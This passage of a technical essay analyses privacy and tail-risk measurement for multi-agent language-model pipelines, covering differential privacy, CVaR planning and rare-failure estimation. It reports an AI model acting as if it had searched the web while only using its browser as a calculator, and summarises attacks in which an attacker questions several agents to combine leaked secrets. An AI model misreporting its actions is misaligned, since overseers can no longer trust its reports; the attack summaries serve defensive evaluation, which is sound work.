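Shabadi and Alur score a composition by taking the maximum over agents for privacy as well as for safety, which fails to capture how privacy loss accumulates. Suppose three agents each answer the HIV question by randomised response with ε = 1. All three answers are true in 39% of runs, and the total loss is then 3, which multiplies the odds by 20, but the maximum over the agents is only 1. In another 16% of runs, two of the three answers are false, so the outputs mislead the attacker and the total is −1, but the maximum is still 1.

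The maximum is correct if the agents' outputs concern different patients, because each patient then has at most one loss and the largest is that of the most exposed patient. Counts of exposed records, in contrast, add up across different patients, and a second leak of the same record does not increase the count.

### Rényi differential privacy

Mironov's answer to rare total breaches is to limit an exponential average of the loss. A system satisfies Rényi differential privacy of order λ, where λ is greater than 1, if for every pair of neighbours

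(1/(λ − 1)) · ln E[ e^((λ − 1)L) ] ≤ ε

As λ approaches 1, the left-hand side approaches the mean loss, and as λ grows, it approaches the maximum loss. For any λ above 1, even a tiny chance of an infinite loss makes the left-hand side infinite, so a finite ε rules out total disclosure.

These limits add up across releases at each order, so privacy loss can again be treated as a budget. For example, releasing 100 counts, each with noise of standard deviation 20, uses as much of the budget as releasing one count with noise of standard deviation 2.

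A limit of this kind converts into approximate differential privacy with parameters ε + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1) and δ. For a given pair of datasets, choosing the best order makes the first parameter equal to the entropic value-at-risk of the privacy loss at level δ. The common reading of δ is therefore safe for a guarantee obtained in this way, because the chance of exceeding the converted limit really is at most δ, even after later processing. The price is the pessimism that made entropic value-at-risk a poor choice for counting records. For the noisy HIV count at a limit of 1:

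| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| δ in approximate differential privacy | 0.7% |
| Chance that the loss exceeds 1 | 4.0% |
| The same chance after the worst later processing | 9.3% |
| Rényi upper bound on that chance | 21.6% |

The guarantee is also weaker for rare events, as Mironov acknowledges. With ε = 0.1 at order 10, one person's data can raise the probability of an event from 50% to at most 58.6%, but it can make a one-in-a-million event more than four times as likely. So someone deciding whether to share their data would have to know how likely the harm already was.

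### The average person and the most exposed person

An average over patients can hide the people who bear most of the risk. Over 10,000 runs, pipeline A exposes about 3,000 records. These exposures could fall on all 50,000 patients equally, or only on 500 patients with common surnames:

| Patients at risk | Average chance of exposure | Highest chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
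| 500 with common surnames | 1.0% | 99.8% |

The average is lower in the second case because the same few people are exposed repeatedly. A clinic trying to minimise the average would prefer the arrangement that almost certainly exposes 500 patients.

The same choice arises in an attack-based audit. An auditor runs the system many times with and without a patient's record, and an attacker guesses from each output whether the record was included. Suppose the attacker always guesses correctly for 50 patients with rare diseases and does no better than chance for everyone else. Average accuracy is 50.05%, which is close to chance even though those 50 patients have no privacy. Averaging over the most exposed 1% of patients gives 55%, which could still be dismissed as small. Differential privacy requires its limit to hold for every person, so the matching audit measures the attacker's accuracy on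 the most exposed patient.

Such an audit can disprove a claimed guarantee. Approximate differential privacy limits the attacker's rate of correct detections to at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. If an attack on one patient detects her record 40% of the time with 1% false alarms, and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 40, or about 3.7. An unsuccessful attack proves much less, because a better attacker might succeed.

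Looking for the most exposed person can also produce false alarms. If the attacker makes 100 yes-or-no guesses about each of 50,000 patients and has no information about any of them, the highest score for any patient will still be about 70 correct guesses. The auditor should retest the patients who seem most exposed on fresh runs.

A limit on each individual's privacy loss may still be too weak for a family whose records resemble each other. Dwork and Rothblum note that the standard result for a group of s people multiplies ε by s and δ by s · e^(s − 1), so for a family of four, δ grows about 80-fold.

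### Disclosures that combine across language-model agents

Language-model agents can together reveal a secret that none of them reveals alone. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such agents, calls this "composition" and describes it as the privacy failure most specific to agents and the one that step-by-step controls address least.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) measured privacy leakage from combining agents' answers in 119 scenarios. Each defending agent held one table that looked harmless, such as customer numbers with names, customer numbers with purchases, or insurance claims. An attacker who questioned the agents in turn could learn, for example, that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, had bought equipment to monitor his heart. Other questions also required combining tables but had harmless answers, so that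 a defence could not score well by refusing everything.

The table compares three defences. In the first, agents reason step by step before answering. In the second, they also estimate what the questioner already knows and could work out. In the third, they share their question-and-answer histories and vote, and a single vote is enough to block an answer.

| Defending model | Defence | Sensitive cases blocked | Harmless questions answered |
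|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning only | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Estimating the questioner's knowledge | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Shared vote | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning only | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Estimating the questioner's knowledge | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shared vote | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning only | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 | Estimating the questioner's knowledge | 94.2% | 61.6% |
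| GPT-5 | Shared vote | 88.0% | 66.3% |

Under the first defence, Qwen3-32B blocked 31.1% of the sensitive cases, but 31.1% of the harmless questions also failed, so there is no sign that it could tell the two apart. The same is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Patil and colleagues credit collaboration for the shared vote's good balance between blocking sensitive cases and answering harmless questions, but their results leave room for doubt. A single Qwen3-32B agent voting several times with itself blocked 97.1% of sensitive cases and answered 57.4% of harmless questions. The average of these two rates is only about one point lower than for the shared vote. For GPT-5, showing each agent a list of sensitive combinations and its past questions did as well as either of the more elaborate defences.

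The attacker received a correct plan for each scenario, which makes these tests harder for the defences than many real attacks. But the attacker was always Qwen3-32B, and a stronger model might have extracted more. Even in the best result, 2.9% of sensitive cases leaked, so none of the defences would meet a 1% limit for such questions.

Leakage can also build up along a pipeline even when no attacker asks questions. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) models this with mutual information, which measures how much the final output reveals on average about all the agents' private data. The model assumes private data reaches later agents only through the outputs passed along the pipeline, which is false if the agents also share a log or a memory.

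Mutual information is an average, so it is also a poor measure of tail risk. For a yes-or-no secret, a system that reveals the answer in 1% of runs and nothing otherwise has a mutual information of 0.01 bits. A system whose output always allows a guess that is right 56% of the time has the same mutual information, but only the first system ever reveals anyone's secret with certainty.

Patil and colleagues correctly note that combined leakage can occur even when the individual agents have privacy guarantees from training. This doesn't show that differential privacy fails to compose, because a guarantee from training covers the training data, not the tables an agent looks up while it works. An agent that states John's customer number exactly has infinite privacy loss for that fact, however harmless the fact seems. Differential privacy would therefore count that answer as a total disclosure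 even before anyone combined it with another.

For most language-model agents, nobody can calculate the privacy loss. A model chooses its words with some randomness, but no designer has calibrated that randomness to the data, and a patient's name might appear in a letter only if the agent has read her file. Adding enough noise to hide the file would ruin a referral letter, which is meant to pass on the file's contents.

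The clinic can still guarantee that the privacy loss is exactly 0 for every patient not named in the request. If software outside the model lets the agents read only the named patient's file, the letter can't depend on anyone else's record. This restriction wouldn't stop the attacks Patil and colleagues studied, because each agent in those attacks already had access to only one table. Stopping them requires a limit on what one questioner can obtain from all the agents together.

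## Splitting a risk limit across the steps of a run

So far, the clinic has chosen a whole pipeline before the first request arrives. Many systems also make choices during a run. For example, a router could read the retrieved passages and then choose which writing agent gets them. The router acts at only one point in the run, but the clinic needs a rule for it that keeps the tail risk of the whole run low.

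The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state after an action, and the loss each step adds. In the clinic, a state could be "the passages contain several patients' files", and an action could be a call to a particular writing agent. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

### Why the mean can be optimised one step at a time

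Let V(s) be the lowest mean loss that any policy can achieve from state s to the end of the run. Then

V(s) = min over a of { E[loss of a in s] + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) }

where a is an action and s′ a possible next state. One solves this for the last step first and works backwards. It works because the mean loss of a run is a weighted average of the mean losses after each possible next state, so lowering any of them lowers the total.

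Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, identify two conditions that a measure must meet before this method can optimise it. One is that the ranking of two options must not change when both are mixed with the same third option. VaR and CVaR do not meet this condition. For example, CVaR at 1% ranked pipeline D above C for referral letters alone, but C above D once other requests were included.

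The second condition is that losses already incurred must not change the ranking. Expected harm on a steep severity scale does not meet this condition. If harm grows with the square of the number of records leaked, a certain leak of 10 records has lower expected harm than a 40% chance of leaking 20 (100 against 160). If the run has already leaked 100 records, the 40% chance has the lower expected total harm (11,760 against 12,100).

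The mean and the exponential average (1/λ) · ln E[e^(λL)] are the only measures that vary continuously with the loss distribution and meet both conditions. Marthe and colleagues proved this for runs of fixed length in which later losses count as much as earlier ones. The result still holds if the whole loss distribution is stored for each state instead of one number.

### Plans that the router abandons midway

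Suppose the retrieval agent returns several patients' files mixed together in 1% of runs, and all other runs expose no records. The router can send mixed files to a cautious writer, which always exposes 20 records, or to a filtering writer, which exposes 1,000 records in 1% of these cases and none in the rest.

| Writer for mixed files | CVaR at 1%, before the run | CVaR at 1%, once the files are mixed |
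|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 20 |
| Filtering | 10 | 1,000 |

Before the run, the worst 1% of runs are exactly those with mixed files, so CVaR at 1% is the average over all of them, and the filtering writer is better. But if the router recalculates CVaR at 1% when it receives mixed files, it averages over only the worst 1% of those cases and switches to the cautious writer. This raises the CVaR of the whole system from the planned 10 to 20.

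Researchers call this time inconsistency. The example has the same structure as one in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021). Practitioners usually reapply the same measure at each step, according to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011).

Either choice of writer can be correct, since the first limits harm over all requests and the second limits harm whenever files are mixed. If the clinic wants to limit harm over all requests, the router should use a risk level of 100% instead of 1% once files are mixed, because all of those runs already belong to the worst 1% overall. At 100%, the router compares the writers by their mean exposure.

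### Carrying a remaining risk level

This suggests a general method, in which the system carries a remaining risk level from state to state and adjusts it after each step. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the method is exact for VaR. They score rewards, where higher is better, so the signs are reversed here. If a run reaches state s with probability p_s, then

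VaR_α(L) = min over β of max over s of VaR_β_s(L given s), where Σ p_s · β_s ≤ α

and β_s is the risk level assigned to state s. The loss stays at or below a threshold in at least 1 − α of all runs exactly when some division of α lets every state meet that threshold at its own level. No union bound is necessary, because the states are alternatives and a run can't use up the shares of two of them at once.

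If files were mixed in 5% of runs and the other runs never leaked, the runs with mixed files could use the whole 1% budget. Their remaining risk level would be 1%/5% = 20%, so any writer that leaks in at most 20% of those runs would keep the system's VaR at 0.

The method also works for choosing actions, because the division of α and the actions are both chosen to minimise VaR, and the order of two minimisations doesn't matter. One can therefore find the best action for each combination of state and remaining risk level, working backwards from the last step. Hau and colleagues extend the proof to runs of any fixed length.

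They also corrected an earlier version of the method, which used a slightly different quantile. The difference matters for discrete losses. If a pipeline leaks 1,000 records in exactly 1% of runs and none in the rest, VaR at 1% is 0, but the earlier version's quantile is 1,000.

### Why the same method fails for CVaR

For a fixed policy, CVaR also splits exactly:

CVaR_α(L) = max over ζ of Σ ζ_s · CVaR_(αζ_s/p_s)(L given s)

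Here ζ_s is the share of the tail that passes through state s. The shares add up to 1, and no state can contribute more runs to the tail than pass through it. The formula has a maximum because the tail consists of the worst runs, whichever states they pass through.

In 2015, Chow and colleagues used this formula to choose policies as well, by picking the best action separately for each state and risk level. Many later papers adopted the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues showed that the method can give the wrong answer no matter how finely one divides the risk levels.

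Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and α = 50%. With the signs reversed, so that a negative loss is a gain, it looks like this:

| Starting state | Action | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gamble | 50 with probability 40%, −100 with probability 60% |
| First | Play safe | 0 |
| Second | No choice | −10 |

If the system gambles, the worst half of runs consists of the 20% with a loss of 50 and another 30% with a loss of −10. The CVaR is (0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 14. If it plays safe, the worst half consists of all the runs from the first state, and the CVaR is 0. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0.

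The step-by-step method gives −4. To see why, let ζ be the share of the tail that comes from the first state. The formula then has these values before one takes the maximum:

| ζ | Play safe | Gamble | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 40% | −6 | 14 | −6 |
| 60% | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 100% | 0 | −40 | −40 |

Each action's CVaR is the highest value in its column. The better action has the lower CVaR, which is 0. The method instead takes the lower value in each row and then the highest of those, which is −4. Expressed as rewards, as in the paper, the method gives 4 when the true optimum is 0.

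The order of the minimum and the maximum matters because the method lets the action depend on ζ, while ζ actually depends on the action. In the first state, the method plays safe if the remaining risk level is below 60% and gambles if it is above 60%. But if the system plays safe, all of the first state's runs are in the tail, so its risk level is 100% and the method would gamble. If the system gambles, only 40% of those runs are in the tail, and the method would play safe at that level. No policy achieves a CVaR of −4.

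VaR avoids the problem because its split takes a minimum over risk levels. The split also takes a maximum over states, but each state has its own action, so choosing the actions separately does not change the result.

The error can also lead to a bad choice of action. In a second example from Hau and colleagues, also at α = 50%, the method gives a CVaR of −100 and selects an action whose true CVaR is 0, rejecting one whose CVaR is −50. Such errors can occur at any α between 0 and 1, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

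Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced these errors to conflicts between the risk levels a policy uses and those its true tail requires. They also proved that the value calculated for a policy that depends on the remaining risk level never exceeds its true CVaR, so any error makes the system look safer than it is. An engineer can check the result by running the finished policy and estimating its CVaR directly.

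Godbout and Durand showed that a single table of actions that serves every starting risk level does not always exist, although the prospect of one was another attraction of Chow and colleagues' method. In the second example, the best plans for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with a remaining level of 50%, but each requires a different action there.

Splitting a risk limit across steps works less well for entropic value-at-risk than for CVaR. Hau and colleagues found that a split proposed in 2022 for entropic value-at-risk can understate the risk even when the policy is fixed. Their corrected formula works for fixed policies but not for choosing between policies.

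VaR does not account for severity and is thus easier to split correctly across steps than the measures that do. This is a real advantage, but a policy that minimises VaR exactly can still allow huge leaks in the runs that VaR excludes. The advantage also matters less because there is another way to optimise CVaR step by step.

### Tracking the loss so far

In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott published a way to minimise the CVaR of a run's total loss one step at a time. They use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the minimum over c of c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/α, where L is the total loss and α is the tail probability. Both c and the policy are chosen to minimise this expression, so the order of the two minimisations doesn't matter. For a fixed c, the policy only has to minimise the mean excess of L over c. This can be done step by step, provided the state includes the loss accumulated so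 far, because the excess depends on the total loss.

In the two-state counterexample, this method correctly gives 0. It also prevents the router from changing its plan. At α = 1%, the best c is 0. With that threshold, the router compares a mean excess of 10 for the filtering writer with 20 for the cautious one, even after receiving mixed files.

This approach can serve every starting risk level α if its solution covers every c, because α plays no part in minimising the mean excess. Godbout and Durand describe the approach as limited to one starting level, but their stronger objection is that an accumulated loss may have no upper limit. That makes it harder to divide into a manageable number of values than a remaining risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. The clinic would not have this problem if the database capped each run at 20 records, because the running total could take only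 21 values.

Training a neural network this way is harder because feedback comes only at the end of the run, when the total loss is known. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that developers often use workarounds such as capping the rewards. Despite this difficulty, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the approach to learning from human ratings, some of which are false.

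### Nested risk measures

Another alternative is to change the objective so that it splits by construction. A nested risk measure applies CVaR at every step to the CVaR of what follows. For two steps with losses L₁ and L₂, it is

CVaR_α( L₁ + CVaR_α(L₂ given the state after step 1) )

For mixed files, the nested measure at 1% is 20 with the cautious writer and 1,000 with the filtering writer. The router therefore chooses the cautious writer both before and during the run, which removes the inconsistency. But the filtering writer's large leak occurs in only one run in 10,000, and the nested measure counts it as if it happened in every run. With three such steps in a row, the measure would count a one-in-a-million leak the same way.

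The result also depends on where engineers draw the boundaries between steps. If they treated retrieval and filtering as a single step, the same system with the same leaks would have a risk of 10 instead of 1,000. This makes nested measures awkward for comparing compositions with different numbers of agents.

Gagne and Dayan compared the approaches in a small simulated grid. Leaving on the right earned 3, leaving on the left lost 2, and falling off the bottom lost 15. Moving right carried twice the risk of slipping down a row. At α = 18%, a policy that minimised the CVaR of the whole run moved right in every state. A policy that recalculated CVaR at 18% in every state started to the right but turned back after slipping. The nested policy went straight to the nearby exit on the left. At much higher or lower risk levels, the three policies behaved more alike.

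Nesting can work badly for VaR too. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) compared its exact split with other methods on seven small benchmark problems, using VaR at 25%. The exact split matched or beat every alternative on all seven. Nested VaR did worse than optimising the mean on five. On one problem, a walk along a cliff edge, the VaR of the loss was 9.1 for the exact split, 9.7 for optimising the mean and 86.1 for nested VaR.

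No choice of one-step measures fully removes the difference between nested and whole-run CVaR. Shapiro and Li (2026) explain in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that the mean and the maximum over outcomes are the only coherent measures of a loss distribution that one can build from one-step measures of the same kind.

Even a nested measure doesn't guarantee a sensible plan in every state. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) gives a counterexample that holds for nested CVaR at any α below 50%. In a simplified version, half the requests are difficult and always cause a loss of 4, while the other half cause a loss of 1 if the system is careful and 3 if it is careless. The nested CVaR is 4 either way, so the careless plan also counts as optimal. Breaking ties by lowest mean loss would rule it out.

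A nested measure is better when the clinic wants to limit the risk in each situation as it arises, for example to protect the patients whose files have been mixed up. Tracking the accumulated loss is better for a limit on the whole run.

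## Estimating a tail from a limited number of runs

The leak rates of the clinic's pipelines are known only because the pipelines are fictitious. An engineer testing a real pipeline has a finite number of runs, and the runs that determine a tail measure are the least likely to be among them. Pipeline C has about a 3% chance of releasing its archive in 299 runs, so about 97% of tests that size would find no leaks.

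### What a clean test proves

Suppose n independent runs contain no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about

3/n

because ln(0.05) is about −3. Ten thousand clean runs put the rate below 0.03%. Getting it below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. That is the rate the clinic needs to keep the chance of any breach in 10,000 runs to 1%, so the test would be 300 times as long as the deployment. One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

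The 3 in the rule of three depends on the confidence level. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on variants of school arithmetic problems. Where a million runs produced no errors, they report an upper bound on the error rate of 5.3 in a million, because their 99% interval allows only a 0.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side.

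Similar reasoning gives a bound on VaR for any loss distribution. A run's loss is below the VaR at 1% with probability at most 99%. The losses in 299 runs are all below it with probability at most 0.99^299, just under 5%, so the largest of them is an upper bound on the VaR with 95% confidence.

This bound is valid but crude. Pipeline B has a VaR of 0, yet 91% of tests with 299 runs would include at least one of its leaks and give a bound of 1,000. A longer test can use a lower-ranked loss as its 95% upper bound, such as the 84th largest of 10,000. For pipeline B, that bound would still be 1,000 in about a third of tests, because a leak rate of 0.8% is hard to distinguish from 1%.

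No such bound exists for CVaR unless the loss has a known ceiling. Whatever the test shows, the pipeline could have another fault that is too rare to appear and releases K records with probability q. That fault adds about qK/α to CVaR, which can be any size if K has no limit. With a ceiling, a clean test does limit CVaR:

| Clean runs | Failure rate at most | CVaR at 1%, ceiling of 50,000 records | CVaR at 1%, ceiling of 20 records |
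|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 50,000 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,500 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 15 | 0.006 |

Capping the database at 20 records per run lowers the bound as much as making the 10,000-run test 2,500 times longer.

### Quantile and conformal risk control

Most tests contain some losses, and the bound then has to use all of them. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) does this for the mean, VaR, CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles. It computes a band that contains the whole loss distribution with, say, 95% confidence, then takes the highest risk of any distribution in the band as the bound. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses such bounds to choose prompts for language models.

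The simplest band allows the true share of runs at or below any loss to differ from the observed share by

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the permitted chance of error. (The γ in Shabadi and Alur's sampling theorem has the same form.) With 10,000 runs and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.36 percentage points. That is wider than a 1% tail, so the bound on both VaR and CVaR at 1% is the ceiling of 50,000 records even if every run was clean. It takes more than 18,400 runs to improve on that. Other bands are narrower near the extremes, but they also have to assume the ceiling for losses beyond the largest one observed. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that the band approach often overestimates risk.

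*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the band by estimating CVaR and its standard error directly. The method discards any answer whose machine-rated toxicity exceeds a cut-off. It uses the loosest cut-off that keeps the upper bound on the CVaR of human ratings within a target. The method is conformal, meaning that it sets the cut-off from past cases and its guarantee extends to new cases drawn in the same way, with no assumptions about the model's internals.

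The experiment used 10,000 prompts with LLaMA 2 7B, 60% of them to set the cut-off. On the rest, CVaR stayed within the target, and the model generated fewer answers before finding an acceptable one than it did with the band methods. But the "human" ratings came from a toxicity classifier, and the smallest tail tested was the worst 10% of runs.

The guarantee is also only approximate for finite samples, and it assumes continuous losses. For example, a test of 6,000 runs of Pipeline C has a 55% chance of containing no breach. The estimated CVaR, its standard error and the supposed 95% upper bound are then all 0, although the true CVaR at 1% is 20.

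All these methods assume that future runs resemble the tested ones. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) bounds how much a change in conditions can increase risk, using total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old and new conditions. If that distance is 0.1 percentage points, the share of runs above a VaR threshold can rise from 1% to at most 1.1%. CVaR at 1% can rise by up to 5,000 records if the ceiling is 50,000.

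### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. An engineer can fit a distribution from one of these families to the largest observed values and extend the curve to values that no test has reached. This method doesn't help with pipeline C, because its losses are all 0 until a run loses 2,000.

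Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a graded quantity behind yes-or-no failures. If a model answers the same request many times, some share p of the answers may be harmful, even when a single answer would probably be safe. They convert p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and take the ten highest scores in a small test. In the extreme tail, the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least ψ should fall roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives a forecast of the highest p among n requests.

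One study used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests for instructions on making dangerous substances to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests to Claude 3 and 3.5 models. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which understates the risk.

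Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every request was too expensive. When Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average forecasting error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because the highest probabilities were much larger. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test, and they always drew the test and deployment requests from the same source.

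### Directing runs towards failures

Importance sampling tests risky inputs more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. If P(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use, Q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure rate in ordinary use is the average over the test of

f(x) · P(x)/Q(x)

Suppose pipeline C's fault occurs only when a request mentions an archived file. Such requests make up 0.1% of normal use, and 10% of them cause a breach. A thousand runs sampled from normal use would produce 0.1 breaches on average, while a thousand runs on these requests alone would produce about 100. Because these requests are 1,000 times as common in the test as in use, each breach is weighted by 0.001, which gives the correct estimate of 0.01%. But this test can't find a second fault that occurs only in other requests, so it should include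 some of those too.

Kim and colleagues used this method because they found that errors cluster. The fraction 2/7 accounted for about 82% of one model's errors on a problem about juggling balls. Their procedure tests random variants of a problem, then shifts towards variants that resemble earlier failures. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision. For every other combination of model and problem, the reduction was at most 17-fold, and for some there was none because the errors were spread too widely. Kim and colleagues left out combinations with too few failures. The procedure can't shift towards failures until one occurs, so it helps least when a test finds none.

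In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept the requests fixed and altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Estimates from 1,000 answers mostly matched direct counts from 10,000.

The direct counts show that testing each request once can miss much of the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once. When it answered each 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless-looking rewordings also changed the estimated risk greatly. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. However, 10,000 answers are too few to confirm the lower figure, and the comparison with direct counts excluded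 requests for which the direct count was zero. The estimation method also needs access to the model's weights, which a clinic that rents a model doesn't have.

Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. They ran 1,000 prompts, kept the 10% with the longest answers, and varied those to get 1,000 new prompts whose answers were all at least as long as the shortest one kept. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. After three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 23% of the answers exceeded 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which gives an estimate of 0.1³ × 0.233, or 0.023%. This took 3,700 runs. Direct sampling would have found about one such answer in the same number of runs.

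The prompts were artificial strings of tokens built from another model's vocabulary. Using a different vocabulary changed the estimate for one Nemotron model from 54.5% to 0.93%, so these figures can be used to compare models but don't predict rates in use. The estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases that Eshra and colleagues checked, but the researchers don't claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events. To use this method on pipeline C, the clinic would first need a score that rises as a breach gets closer, such as the number of files the retrieval agent opens, because the loss has no intermediate values.

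Research on much rarer events has so far used small models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) searched for inputs that make a model produce a chosen token and, for cases where the search fails, extrapolated from the model's internal activations. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared such methods on models with one to four layers, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Input searches often returned exactly zero, while the older activation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but the older activation method could score better when underestimates were penalized far more. As with elicitability, the best method depends on the penalty, so a clinic that fears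 a missed breach more than a false alarm has reason to prefer the higher estimate.

### Errors made by the judge

Even a tiny error rate in detecting harmful answers can matter when such answers are rare. An automated judge decided which of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63% of requests at least one "harmful" answer. But the same judge flagged an answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of Llama's 74%.

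If a share θ of runs are failures, and the judge flags a share r of the failures and a share f of the clean runs, the flagged share is

F = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If 0.1% of runs leak (θ) and the judge flags 90% of leaking runs (r) and 1% of clean runs (f), it flags 1.09% of all runs. In a test of 10,000 runs, that is about 109 flags, of which 9 are real leaks. If the judge reported a leak of 1,000 records in each false alarm, a pipeline that never leaks would have an estimated CVaR of 1,000 records at α = 1%.

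The usual correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, solves this equation for θ:

θ = (F − f)/(r − f)

The formula gives the right answer here, 0.1%, only if f is known very precisely. If the clinic believes f is 0.9%, the formula gives 0.21%, and if the clinic believes f is 1.1%, the result is negative. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about a million runs that people had confirmed to be clean. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false alarms, not missed cases, dominate the error when violations are rare.

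A noisy judge also makes it harder for a good system to pass. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate. For a limit of 0.1%, the flagged rate must be shown to be below 1.09%, but even a system that never fails has a flagged rate of 1%. Such a system would need about 37,000 runs for an even chance of passing at 95% confidence, even if r and f were known exactly. With a judge that made no mistakes, 3,000 runs without a failure would be enough.

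Having people check every flagged run is much cheaper than correcting the total, since the clinic would have to read only 109 traces. But this doesn't recover failures that the judge missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, the judge caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns. With a judge like that, the apparent tail is too small:

| Pipeline | VaR at 1%, true | VaR at 1%, judged | CVaR at 1%, true | CVaR at 1%, judged |
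|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 800 | 160 |

The bound after n clean runs rises from 3/n to 15/n, and calculating the higher bound requires knowing how often the judge detects this type of failure. *Catching One in Five* correctly concludes that, without independent human checks, a flagged rate of zero sets no limit on the true rate. The clinic should therefore also read a random sample of the runs the judge passed, or instead count leaked records from the database log.

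### Changes in use after release

Suppose the requests that trigger pipeline B's fault become 50% more common after release. Its leak rate rises from 0.8% to 1.2%, and its VaR at 1% jumps from 0 to 1,000, although the pipeline itself has not changed. An attacker who chooses the requests can cause a much larger shift.

Few studies have checked forecasts against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did so at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next answer, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, but they were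 more accurate for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the test environment had been identical to the real one. Changes in what users asked were not the main cause. This is encouraging for successive versions of one chatbot, but they caution against applying it to a model with new abilities or tools.

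Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. With about 700,000 answers, they could expect to detect any kind that occurred in at least 0.00286% of answers. This is almost seven times 3/n, because they required ten occurrences before relying on the audit to detect a pattern, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear at all.

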